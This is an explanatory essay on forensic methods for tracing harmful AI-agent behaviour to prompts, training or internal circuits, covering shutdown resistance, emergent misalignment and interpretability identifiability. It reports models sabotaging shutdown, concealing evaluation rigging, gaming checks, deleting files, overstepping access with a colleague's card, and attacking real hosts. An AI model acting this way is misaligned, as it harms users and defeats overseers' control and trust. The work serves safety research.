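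Anthropic's earlier judgement of Mythos 5 is a reason for caution. Before release, the company had described the model's behaviour in its alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. But in the simulated exercise built after the incidents, Opus 4.8 took a severely harmful action in 39% of runs, less than half the rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic had full access to the weights but missed the problem because it had not thought to include an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution in its earlier tests.

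AISI provides an outside check, but not a fully independent one, because it and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings, and a small number of researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. This cooperation does not cover every model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld its then-newest model from AISI's pre-release testing.

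METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, may conduct a further review. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript from the package incident, so anyone can check how Anthropic interpreted the model's reasoning. Checking the 44 NLA signals would also require the model's weights.

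## Telling a trained disposition from a prompt artifact

The office agent's deletion came from one set of weights and one context, so more analysis of that run can't show whether the model or the note was to blame. If the agent deletes the folder in 80 of 100 restarts, the model may be careless, or it may be fairly careful but have read a very convincing note. Patching and steering might show that a "disposable" feature drove the deletion, but not whether that feature would have become active without the note, or whether it already had the same effect before the last stage of training.

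To test whether a harmful output reflects a trained disposition or a prompt artifact, an investigator needs at least four rates. These measure how often the output occurs when the incident prompt and an edited prompt are each run on the retained checkpoint and on a checkpoint from before the suspected training stage. In the examples below, the incident prompt is everything the agent had read before it began to reason about the folder, and the edited prompt omits the note. The percentages are invented and give the share of runs that end in deletion.

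### Three patterns of rates

| | Incident prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incident checkpoint | 80% | 75% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 10% | 8% |

Here the note hardly changes the rate, while the later training raises it by about 70 points with or without the note. This suggests that the model acquired a disposition between the two checkpoints. The investigator should still try other drives, wordings and tasks, because the behavior could survive one edit and still depend on another part of the prompt. They should also check that the earlier checkpoint can delete a folder at all, using a control task in which the owner really does want one deleted. If it often writes invalid commands, its 10% rate may reflect incompetence.

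Internal evidence can help identify the disposition. The model may no longer represent that a folder could be the only copy, or it may represent this and delete the folder anyway. Probes for "only copy", trained separately on each checkpoint, could help distinguish these cases. If suppressing a candidate feature brings both rates, 80% and 75%, down to around 10%, the feature is probably part of the mechanism, and the investigator can look for other tasks that activate it.

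| | Incident prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incident checkpoint | 80% | 2% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 78% | 2% |

The note accounts for nearly all of the difference here and the later training for almost none, which suggests a prompt artifact. This rules out the training between the two checkpoints as the main cause, but not the training before that. Both checkpoints may have inherited a tendency to trust any note, and testing for this would require other notes and an even earlier checkpoint. Patching between the two prompts would show how the note influenced the command. Comparing the internals of the two checkpoints would be less useful because the behaviour did not change between them.

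| | Incident prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incident checkpoint | 80% | 5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 6% | 4% |

Now neither the note nor the training is enough alone. The note adds 75 points on the incident checkpoint and 2 on the earlier one, so the interaction is

(80 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 73 points

The deletion reflects a trained disposition that needs a trigger in the prompt. An investigator who tested only the incident checkpoint would see the rate fall from 80% to 5% when the prompt changed, and would call the deletion a prompt artifact. If the investigator instead compared checkpoints using only the incident prompt, the rise from 6% to 80% would look like evidence of a general disposition.

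The internal difference may be hard to spot here, because a "test copy" feature could be equally active in both checkpoints even if only the later one acts on it. To test this, the investigator can take the note's activations from a run with the note and insert them into a run of the same checkpoint without it. If this restores the deletion only in the later checkpoint, training probably changed what the model does with the information.

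With 100 runs for each of the four rates, the standard error of that interaction is about 5.5 points, so 73 points is far beyond chance. Rare harms are much harder to test this way. If the rates were 4%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the interaction would be 3 points with a standard error of 2.6 points, and reducing that error to 0.6 points would take about 2,000 runs per rate.

Both checkpoints should be run from a point before the incident model's reasoning begins. An earlier checkpoint that is given this reasoning may follow it and carry out the deletion, which would make the first or third pattern look like the second. The investigator may also want to run both from a later point, to learn how easily each checkpoint abandons that reasoning.

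### Model forensics

Researchers have begun to treat such investigations as a field. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, presents six agentic environments in which models do something concerning. Under its protocol, investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the environment. Because nobody knows the true reason for an action, the researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments.

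The companion post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the case for "model forensics". Its example is a coding agent that deletes the code monitoring it. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was evading oversight, it would work around the filter, and the developer would need much more expensive safeguards.

The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results after researchers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic found that the model had interpreted the material as a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack it through text it reads, and that it had been trained to ignore such text. A behaviour with a benign explanation is therefore not always a prompt artifact, since a trained disposition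 produced this one. The researchers chose the ten cases to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often alarming behaviour is benign.

The post defines misalignment as an action the system knew went against the user's intent, and a mistake as harm it did not realise it was causing. Either could come from a lasting disposition. The researchers' study of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, separates the question of whether the behaviour was misalignment or a mistake from the question of whether it came from such a disposition. The researchers asked the model to add an automatic check to a code library and commit a small file. Existing errors in the library blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs the model got around the check instead of fixing them. Its reasoning often included complaints that fixing them would be a lot of work.

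The rate of workarounds fell smoothly as the number of errors fell, as expected if laziness was the cause. When asked about the situation in the third person, the model never advised leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers concluded that the model had a real disposition to avoid effort.

They then looked for signs that the model knew the user would object. When the model could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it did not choose a narrower review after cheating. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence that it didn't know, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. Changes to the task also cannot show which training made the model lazy.

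### What an edit can miss

Prompt edits can miss redundant causes, just as ablations can. For example, in *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, then let it discover that the company's main client was using the product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model raised concerns in the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, the largest effect of any single edit.

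The client's country affected the rate, but stronger causes hid its effect at first. When the researchers moved the client from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate fell from 65% to 59%, which was within the noise. After they removed several other reasons for concern, including a cue that the company had misdescribed its business, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

Redundant cues could also make a triggered disposition look like a general one. If the office folder's name and the note were each enough to trigger deletion in the incident checkpoint, removing only the note might lower the deletion rate only from 80% to 75%, as in the first table. The earlier checkpoint's low rates would still be evidence that training contributed, but the investigator would be wrong to conclude that the model deletes folders without any cue.

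The warning-shot post notes that an edit can also fail by removing only part of the factor in question or by accidentally changing something else. The post therefore recommends updating very little when a predicted effect doesn't appear, unless a control has shown that the experiment could have detected it.

When earlier checkpoints are unavailable, investigators can compare different models. Aditya and Gerson gave several models a note saying that an earlier instance of the same model had rigged an evaluation to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. DeepSeek R1 concealed the rigging in 46.9% of runs. When the note instead blamed a whistleblowing employee, R1's rate fell to 7.4%, while the other models' rates fell by at most half. R1 often reasoned that it should be consistent with its earlier self, and repeatedly resampling to remove those sentences lowered concealment to 33.0%.

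This suggests that something about R1's weights made the source of the note unusually important. But R1 differs from the other models in its architecture, data and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which was responsible. Comparing two checkpoints from one training run could help narrow down the cause, because they differ in far fewer ways.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. In their version, the model learned partway through that requesting the next problem would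 shut down its machine. They counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
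| Nothing in advance, with shutdown ordered only after the task | 100% |

Each rate comes from about 1,000 runs. With the instruction about precedence, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning also showed doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

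Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. Palisade found that the DeepMind wording did not bring resistance to zero in every model. The two groups are closer than this exchange suggests, since Palisade says it never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and it also attributes the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete the task.

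People still disagree about what the 100% figures mean. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one critic argued that the models may have reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and that an explicit order outweighed this. The objection is sound for the order, because telling a model that shutdown takes precedence gives it a strong new reason to comply, which can stop the behaviour whatever caused it.

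The condition in the last row of the table provides better evidence because it removes the conflict without adding an order. A strong survival drive should cause some resistance even after the maths is done, but there was none in 1,000 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of resistance at about 0.3%. However, a tendency to put the task ahead of other instructions would also be consistent with full compliance in this condition. These results therefore count against a strong survival drive but leave open whether training gave the models an excessive drive to finish. A developer could test that by running the original prompt and the conflict-free version on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

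### Comparing a model's internals before and after training

Model diffing makes the same comparison using the model's internals. Its best-known use concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned, so the effect came from the advice being wrong, not from its subject.

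To find out what had changed, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training. They then followed these steps:

1. Give the original and the fine-tuned model the same 44 prompts, chosen to bring out misaligned answers, and record the SAE features.
2. For each feature, calculate how much its average value rose:

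   Δᵢ = average fᵢ after fine-tuning − average fᵢ before

3. Keep the 1,000 features that rose most, and add each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers become misaligned.
4. For the strongest candidates, subtract the direction in the misaligned models to see whether their answers improve.
5. Interpret the features that pass by reading the texts that activate them most.

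The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. They found ten features that could push the original model towards misalignment and the fine-tuned models away from it. The most effective was the "toxic persona" feature. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

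Suppressing this feature removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice, so the feature explains misalignment in some of the fine-tuned models better than in others. OpenAI also describes steering as imprecise, since steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

This causal claim is stronger than any an investigator could make from the misaligned model alone. The feature rose after training on bad advice, rose much less after training on good advice, and could be used to increase or decrease the behaviour. But the researchers knew which data they had added and could produce the behaviour on demand. The last stage of training for a commercial model mixes thousands of tasks, and each may shift different features.

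### Why a changed feature need not be the cause

The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by how much it rose. The nine features that rose more controlled misalignment less, and 990 of the 1,000 features that rose most did not make the final set. Ranking features by change therefore only identifies candidates, and steering is needed to find which ones affect misalignment.

Any fine-tuning changes a model's style, formatting and expectations about the subject, and the features for all of these can become more active together. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found such shifts even on unrelated text. The bad behaviour itself may also make a feature more active. If an investigator records activations while a model is writing a threat, features for threats will be active whatever led the model to write it. Recording activations on the prompt, before the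 model has answered, largely avoids this problem.

Without a control model trained on good data, researchers can attribute too much of a feature's rise to the bad data. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a partial replication of OpenAI's work, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. For each layer, the researchers compared the average activations just before the reply, before and after fine-tuning, and looked for the SAE features whose directions were most similar to the difference. They found features for villains, manipulation and sarcasm, much as OpenAI had. In Llama, however, the misalignment features also rose after training on good medical advice, by a smaller but still surprising amount.

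The researchers then removed ten of these features from one layer of each model. Misaligned answers became much less common but did not disappear. So the features probably cause part of the effect, and the rest probably comes from other features, other layers or whatever the SAE failed to capture.

A feature can also matter because its activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the useful ones concerned answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the feature that fell most, which the post calls the assistant persona feature, reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent.

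Suppressing many of the features that best restored alignment did little to misalign the original model. OpenAI calls these protective features, in contrast to the toxic persona, which drives misalignment. Losing the assistant persona may not be enough to cause misalignment, even though restoring it fixes the model. An investigator who tested only whether restoring a feature fixes the model would have missed this difference.

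Comparing average activations can miss a cause. If training changed only what the office agent does with the "test copy" feature, the feature's activation would stay the same. This is another reason to estimate each feature's effect on the output, as latent attribution does.

### What checkpoints from the middle of training add

Comparing two checkpoints shows that something changed but not when. Developers often save many more in between, and these can narrow down the timing. Suppose the share of harmful runs is 0% at the start of a training stage, 0% after 100 steps, 12% after 200 and 40% after 300. Feature A rises between steps 0 and 100, while feature B rises only after step 200. B can't have started the harmful behaviour, although it may have made it worse. A remains a candidate, and so does everything else that changed before step 200.

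A feature that rises before misaligned behaviour appears could also serve as a warning. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes predicted misalignment before the sampled answers showed any. This may be partly because an average activation can reveal a small shift long before one answer in a hundred is misaligned. An investigator who sees a feature rise early should therefore rerun the behavioural test with many more samples before concluding that the feature changed before the behaviour did.

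The timing also narrows the search through the training data, since only the text and tasks from before the rise could have started it. But if two new kinds of task entered the mix at step 100, the checkpoints can't separate their effects. The developer can go back to the step 100 checkpoint and train two branches, one with a given kind of task and one without. This takes far more compute than replaying saved checkpoints, and it is the only one of these comparisons that changes the training itself.

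### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Retraining the model without each suspect example would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the result. The classic tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017, and in 2023 a team mostly at Anthropic applied it to large language models.

Let L(C) be the log-loss of a harmful completion C, and L(z) the loss on one training example z. The influence of z is

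influence(z) = ∇L(C) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients measure how each loss responds to a small change in the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and describes the curvature of that loss. Where the curvature is high, changing the weights would raise the loss on the other training examples more, so z can move the weights less. A positive influence means counting z more heavily in training would make C more likely.

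Suppose a model has only one weight, the gradients are 3 and 4, and the curvature is 2. The influence is then 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. With 6,000 training examples, removing this one lowers the log-probability of C by 6/6,000, or 0.001, a negligible amount. If the effects add up, removing 600 like it would lower the log-probability by 0.6, making C about 55% as likely as before.

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum and that removing the examples would change the weights only slightly. Both assumptions are doubtful for a large model.

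*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested the method on emergent misalignment. It ranked bad-advice examples by estimated influence and trained models on different selections. Models trained on the high-influence examples became misaligned more often than those trained on the low-influence ones, so the scores carry information about cause. However, the researchers could not work out what made an example influential. High scores correlated somewhat with wrong and assertive advice, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence. The most influential examples also differed from model to model.

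*Concept Influence* (2026) adds interpretable concepts to the influence calculation. Ordinary influence functions tended to give high scores to examples that resembled the target in syntax, while the new method favoured examples closer to it in meaning. Both methods identified small subsets of the data that caused much of the harmful behaviour, and removing them changed the behaviour predictably. The new method would suit an incident investigation, where a list of examples with similar punctuation would not help explain the output.

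The answer can also depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single approach may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever approach supports the claim they want to make. A developer that would benefit from blaming an outside dataset should therefore choose its methods before seeing the results, and report the results from all of them.

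*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) discusses a further difficulty that arises with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own training text, so there is no fixed dataset from which to remove an example. Removing one episode would change the weights and therefore the text of every later episode. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from this kind of training.

### Anthropic's search for the origin of biased reasoning

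Anthropic tried to find the training cause of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model kept explaining away signs that its targets were real. It first tested behaviour, using 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to rationalise breaking a rule or dismissing evidence. It ran each scenario five times per model and had another model grade the bias from 1 (best) to 10.

Most of the older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, lower than most of them but higher than the earlier Mythos Preview, which scored 2.4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. During the reinforcement learning of Opus 5, checkpoint scores fell from 4.4 early on to 1.9 in the middle and 1.7 at the end. In that model, at least, the bias was present near the start and later training reduced it.

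Anthropic then used language-model classifiers to search the training episodes. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and in about 2% late. In the most common form, the model decided that breaking a rule didn't matter because the tests would not check for it. The model used the excuse that the situation was not real in only 0.5% of the flagged episodes.

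A separate scan for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused in this way found them in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks where faults made the intended solution unavailable. In one such task, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, which was true. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when unsure, because so many training environments are simulations.

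This origin is plausible, but the rates don't distinguish it from other explanations. Within the affected family of tasks, the excuse fell from 0.65% to 0.14% as Mythos 5 trained. Opus 5 ended higher, at 0.21%, yet scored much better on the biased-reasoning test. Anthropic takes the lack of any increase as a sign that its environments were not directly rewarding the behaviour, but training could maintain the habit without making it more frequent. It would help to know whether episodes with the excuse earned more reward than other attempts at the same task.

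Anthropic found no single root cause. Its best causal evidence comes from changing the training. The company had built a few training environments to teach restraint, such as one that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. The comparison can't isolate the environments' effect, because the released version was also trained with a new penalty for unnecessary questions.

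Later, Anthropic returned to a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and trained a branch with a wider set of alignment environments.

| Checkpoint | Average bias score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Midway, where the branches split | 5.2 | 6 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The bias decreased in both branches, but about twice as much in the one with the extra environments. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out the early environments, and believes the omission probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The scores support the narrower claim that more of this training would have reduced the bias. They don't show where the bias came from, since it was already at 5.2 before the branches split. The test used only 12 scenarios, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

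Another experiment shows that training can instil a disposition to attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested attacked the site. A variant of Opus 4.8, deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task), attacked it in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 did not attack in the same scenario, so the extra training must account for the difference. But Mythos 5 did not attack in this simulation either, so the result can't be applied to Mythos 5's own incident.

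The branches of Mythos 5 could provide a comparison closer to that incident. Anthropic could run all three checkpoints from a point before the model committed to publishing its malicious package, both with the original transcript and with the plain statement that the host was real. If the midway checkpoint published the package as often as the final model did, the cause would lie in training before that checkpoint.

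## Why several internal explanations can fit the same run

Suppose two teams investigate the office agent's deletion separately. Each finds a different circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour, and each circuit passes that team's tests. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense, so that only one explanation of a given behaviour passes a given set of tests.

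### Two circuits for one warning

A few logic gates are enough to show how different internal explanations can fit the same run. Suppose the office agent asks the owner for confirmation whenever the note and the backup log disagree about whether the folder has a backup. The model could have one gate that turns on when at least one source reports a backup (EITHER) and another that turns on when both do (BOTH), and ask when EITHER is on and BOTH is off. Or it could have one gate for cases where only the note reports a backup (NOTE-ONLY) and another for cases where only the log does (LOG-ONLY), and ask when one of them is on.

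| Note reports a backup | Log reports a backup | EITHER − BOTH | NOTE-ONLY + LOG-ONLY | Agent asks the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | No |

Nobody can tell these circuits apart from the outputs, because they agree in all four cases. If the model contained only one of them, its activations would settle the matter, since EITHER is on when both sources report a backup while NOTE-ONLY and LOG-ONLY are off. But suppose the model contains all four gates and asks the owner when

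EITHER − BOTH + NOTE-ONLY + LOG-ONLY

is above 0.5. An investigator can delete NOTE-ONLY and LOG-ONLY and still get the right output every time, or delete EITHER and BOTH instead with the same result. Of the 15 possible sets of gates, six reproduce the output in every case. As with redundant causes under patching, a team that stops at the first set that works could miss the other circuit.

The label on a component can be ambiguous too. Let n be the number of sources that report a backup, and take a network with two neurons:

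x = n

y = ReLU(n − 0.5)

The network asks the owner when 3x − 4y is above 0.5. This expression is 0, 1 and 0 for n = 0, 1 and 2, so the network also asks exactly when the sources disagree. One investigator might count x as on at 1 or above and y as on only at 1.5, which makes x the EITHER gate and y the BOTH gate. Another might count x as on only at 2 and y as on at 0.5 or above, which swaps the labels. Both descriptions match every activation and every output.

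Here the investigator can use a patch to tell the explanations apart. They take a run with n = 0 and replace x with its value from a run with n = 1. The expression becomes 3, so the network asks the owner, as expected if x is EITHER. If x were BOTH, both gates would still be off and the network should not ask.

### Counting explanations in trained networks

Patching does not always narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR). The network was small enough that they could try every circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

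They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' gates under patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to place their gates onto neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once lowered the counts, so a model that has to do many things may have fewer alternative explanations. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

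These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. In the warning example, four of the six working sets add spare gates to one of the other two, and the 85 circuits probably include similar cases. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm found in two places as two explanations. But two different algorithms passed the patching test perfectly, which double counting doesn't explain. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

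### Different circuits that do the same work

In language models, some of this variety turns out to be harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found only for one frequency group also worked for the others. A core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Repeating the search on the same group also gave different circuits, so the search method caused much of the variety.

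The tests could detect a real difference. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same procedure found that the models used different circuits for the two rules. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

Other circuits differ in what they compute. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of one task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples, which suggests the model uses more than one mechanism. So if two teams report different circuits for the office agent, they should test each circuit on the other team's prompts before arguing about which is right. If both circuits work equally well on all the prompts, the teams may have found the same computation.

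### What it costs to rule out alternatives

An investigator who reports that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour is making a much cheaper claim than one who reports that no smaller set would do. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many interventions such claims need. For a permitted error rate α, the expected number is at least

N ≥ ln(1/α) / D

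where D is the information that an average intervention gives for telling the actual mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. With α = 5% and D = 0.01, the investigator needs at least 300 interventions. If D is zero, no number is enough. That is the position of someone who sees only the outputs in the warning example. Looking inside can help a great deal, though. For two small networks with identical outputs, recording a single internal unit was enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

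The researchers then tested claims about attention heads in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from another prompt and checked whether the model switched to that prompt's answer. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough to cause the switch, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no single head was enough took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

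These results weaken the general claim that internal explanations can't be tested. But He and colleagues tested whether certain heads are enough across many similar prompts. An incident supplies only one prompt, so the investigator has to write the others and decide what counts as similar. Even if a test confirms that one set of heads is enough, other sets may be enough too.

Some researchers have looked for an internal property that the data do determine uniquely. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a model's layers as steps in time and fit a linear system to how activations change from layer to layer. They prove that, under their assumptions, one can recover the system's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how its patterns grow, shrink or rotate) from M samples with an error that falls as 1/√M.

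But the eigenvalues do little to explain a particular output. On prompts like the John and Mary sentences, the 16 patterns most relevant to GPT-2 small's answer had a median agreement of only 0.29 between samples. Removing the top eight cut the model's preference for the right name by 25%, while removing eight ordinary principal components cut it by 60%. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". An investigator could estimate the eigenvalues precisely and still not know why the agent deleted the folder.

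### When the map does the explaining

Many researchers use a standard called causal abstraction to decide whether a network carries out a given algorithm. It requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such as "the folder is disposable". Making a change in the network and then applying the map must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm:

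map(network after change) = algorithm after corresponding change

In practice, researchers patch activations and count how often the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this standard becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They assume, most importantly, that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that solves it, because a complex enough map can act as a lookup table. The map identifies the exact input from the activation, looks up the value that the chosen algorithm would have, and writes back an activation that leads to the required output.

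The researchers also trained such maps to test an algorithm for the John and Mary kind of sentence on Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm correctly predicted the effect of every patch. In a separate test on a small network that compared pairs of objects, linear maps fitted much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. Flexible maps fitted almost perfectly at every layer, so they did not indicate any such location.

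A good fit becomes informative if researchers allow only linear maps, because most algorithms will then fail to fit most networks. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear fit improved roughly in step with the model's ability during training. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant concept linearly. If it doesn't, a bad fit may only mean that the map was too simple. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored that way.

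The map can also be checked on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map did poorly on names absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but think it matters less than it seems to. In their view, a complex map can adequately explain one fixed behaviour, but people almost always want an explanation they can use to predict what the system will do next, so the map has to work on new inputs.

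For an incident, a map from activations to "the agent knew this was the only copy" should therefore be simple or work on folders and wordings not used to fit it, and preferably both. The theorem does not apply directly to an NLA, because an NLA makes no patches, but its verbaliser is also one of the more flexible maps.

### Three claims about belief

After an incident like the Mythos 5 break-in, people most want to know whether the model believed its target was real, or meant to do harm. An investigator can make three claims about this, each needing more evidence than the last.

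The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about whether the target is real. A probe that distinguishes real from simulated targets can support this claim if it passes the usual controls. Anthropic's NLA signals about realism are also evidence of this kind.

To make the stronger claim that the model used the information, the investigator needs a successful intervention on the representation. Geiger and colleagues list the ability to be wrong as a further condition for calling something a representation. To test this, the investigator could build a simulated target that looks real. If the "real" direction becomes active there and the model backs off, the direction is behaving like a representation that can be mistaken.

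The strongest claim is that the model has a belief that guides its actions across contexts. Someone who believes a website is real will treat it as real when deciding whether to attack it, email its owner or warn a colleague. To show that a model has a similar belief, the investigator would have to strengthen or weaken the same representation in many unrelated situations and find that the model's choices, answers and plans all change to match. If strengthening it only makes the model write "real" more often, the representation may have more to do with wording than with belief. Even if the pattern held in all of 20 randomly chosen situations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate across similar situations would be about 14%.

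A single transcript is far from enough to identify the internal explanation, because it covers only one situation and because actions depend on goals as well as beliefs. Several combinations of goals and beliefs lead to the same attack.

| Explanation of the attack | If told plainly that the target is real | If told plainly that it is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| The model took the target for a simulation and would avoid real harm | Stops | Continues |
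| It took the target to be real and was indifferent to harm | Continues | Continues |
| It took the target to be real and wanted to harm it | Continues | Stops, or looks for a real target |
| It had no settled view and was following its plan | Stops only if the statement disrupts the plan | Continues |

The log of the attack fits the explanations in all four rows. In the replays, Mythos 5 stopped publishing its package by the original route when a tool output included a statement that the host was real. This is evidence against indifference and a wish to do harm, at least from that point in that run, although the model may have taken the statement as an implied order to stop. The change in behavior does not distinguish the first row from the last, but the model's contradictory answers about its environment fit the last row better.

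To support a claim that the model intended harm, the investigator would need a further test, such as offering it an equally easy way to get the flag without hurting anybody. If harm was a goal, the model should sometimes pass up this safe route, which it would have no reason to do if it was pursuing only the flag.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

A pragmatist would reply that developers need only an explanation that predicts which repair will work, even if it isn't the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, citing the dispute over whether patching a direction can create the cause it finds. Defenders of the method argued that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model.

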